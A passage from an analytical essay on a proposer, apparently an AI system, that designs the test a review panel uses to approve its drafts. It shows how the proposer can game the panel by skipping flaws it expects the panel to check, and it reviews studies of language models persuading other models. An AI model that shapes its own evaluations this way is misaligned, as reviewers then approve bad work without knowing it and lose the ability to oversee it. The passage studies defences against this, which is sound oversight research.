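The most direct remedy for a proposer that designs its own test is to have the panel design the test instead. If the panel checks for all seven flaws, it gets every verdict right. If it checks for four or fewer, it gets 70 verdicts right, the same as with no test. Checking for a fifth flaw raises this to 80, and checking for each further flaw adds another ten.

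An extra check by the panel can also fail if the proposer expects it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who is exactly indifferent would benefit from even a little more evidence. But suppose the hospital announces that its lawyer will look for one of the seven flaws. The proposer can then test for only three of the others. The lawyer's check replaces one of the proposer's, so four flaws are still covered and the panel still approves 60 drafts, 30 of them bad.

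The hospital can avoid this by fixing the proposer's test first and then choosing the lawyer's flaw at random. There is a three in seven chance that the proposer's test missed that flaw, so the panel would get about 74 verdicts right on average. This works only if the proposer doesn't expect the extra check, since it might otherwise change its test, and the hospital can't surprise it for long.

The panel could instead commit to a stricter standard. If it approves only drafts that are at least 90 per cent likely to be good, the proposer has to supply a test that passes no more than one bad draft in 21, and the panel gets nearly 97 verdicts in 100 right. In a footnote, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the limiting case, in which the receiver promises to take the sender's least preferred action unless she is certain. Full disclosure is then always a possible equilibrium. But the promise is hard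 to keep, because a panel that has a draft 80 per cent likely to be good and no time to ask for another will be tempted to approve it. A proposer that expects the panel to give in has no reason to improve its test.

*Information Bargaining* (2025) studies what happens when both sides can make commitments of this kind. It argues that the sender's power comes partly from its private information and partly from making the first proposal. This suggests that a panel that can hold to a strict standard should publish it before the proposer designs anything. The earlier advice to keep the standard private applies to panels that can't hold to a strict one.

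### Can language models do this?

*Information Bargaining* draws its evidence from language models that played both roles in 87 settings. The researchers tried five models and kept two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose answers correlated well enough with published theory. The results show that some models can work out such games when somebody describes them. They are weak evidence about how models behave by themselves, because the researchers chose the two for agreeing with the theory.

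In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used debates from several existing collections to test how well one model could persuade another to support a claim. The listener gave its position on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 raised a small Llama model's support by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points over three. They also trained a much smaller persuader with reinforcement learning, which raised its gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It trained with only one listener but also became more persuasive with most of the others.

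These gains don't show that the models had learned to design tests like the proposer's. No persuader had to commit to a test before seeing the facts, and the scores measure how far the listener moved, not whether the messages were true. A rational listener's beliefs should also, on average, end where they began. Positions on a seven-point scale can still rise a little on average, but a steady rise over hundreds of claims looks more like the ordinary persuasion of a small model. The gains also depended heavily on the listener. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 moved a Mistral model by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved the Llama model.

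A better experiment would give a language model a set of drafts with known flaws, reward it for approvals, and let it choose which flaws to test them for before people voted. The researchers could then compare its choice with the test for four flaws and see whether it chose differently when it didn't know how strict the panel was.
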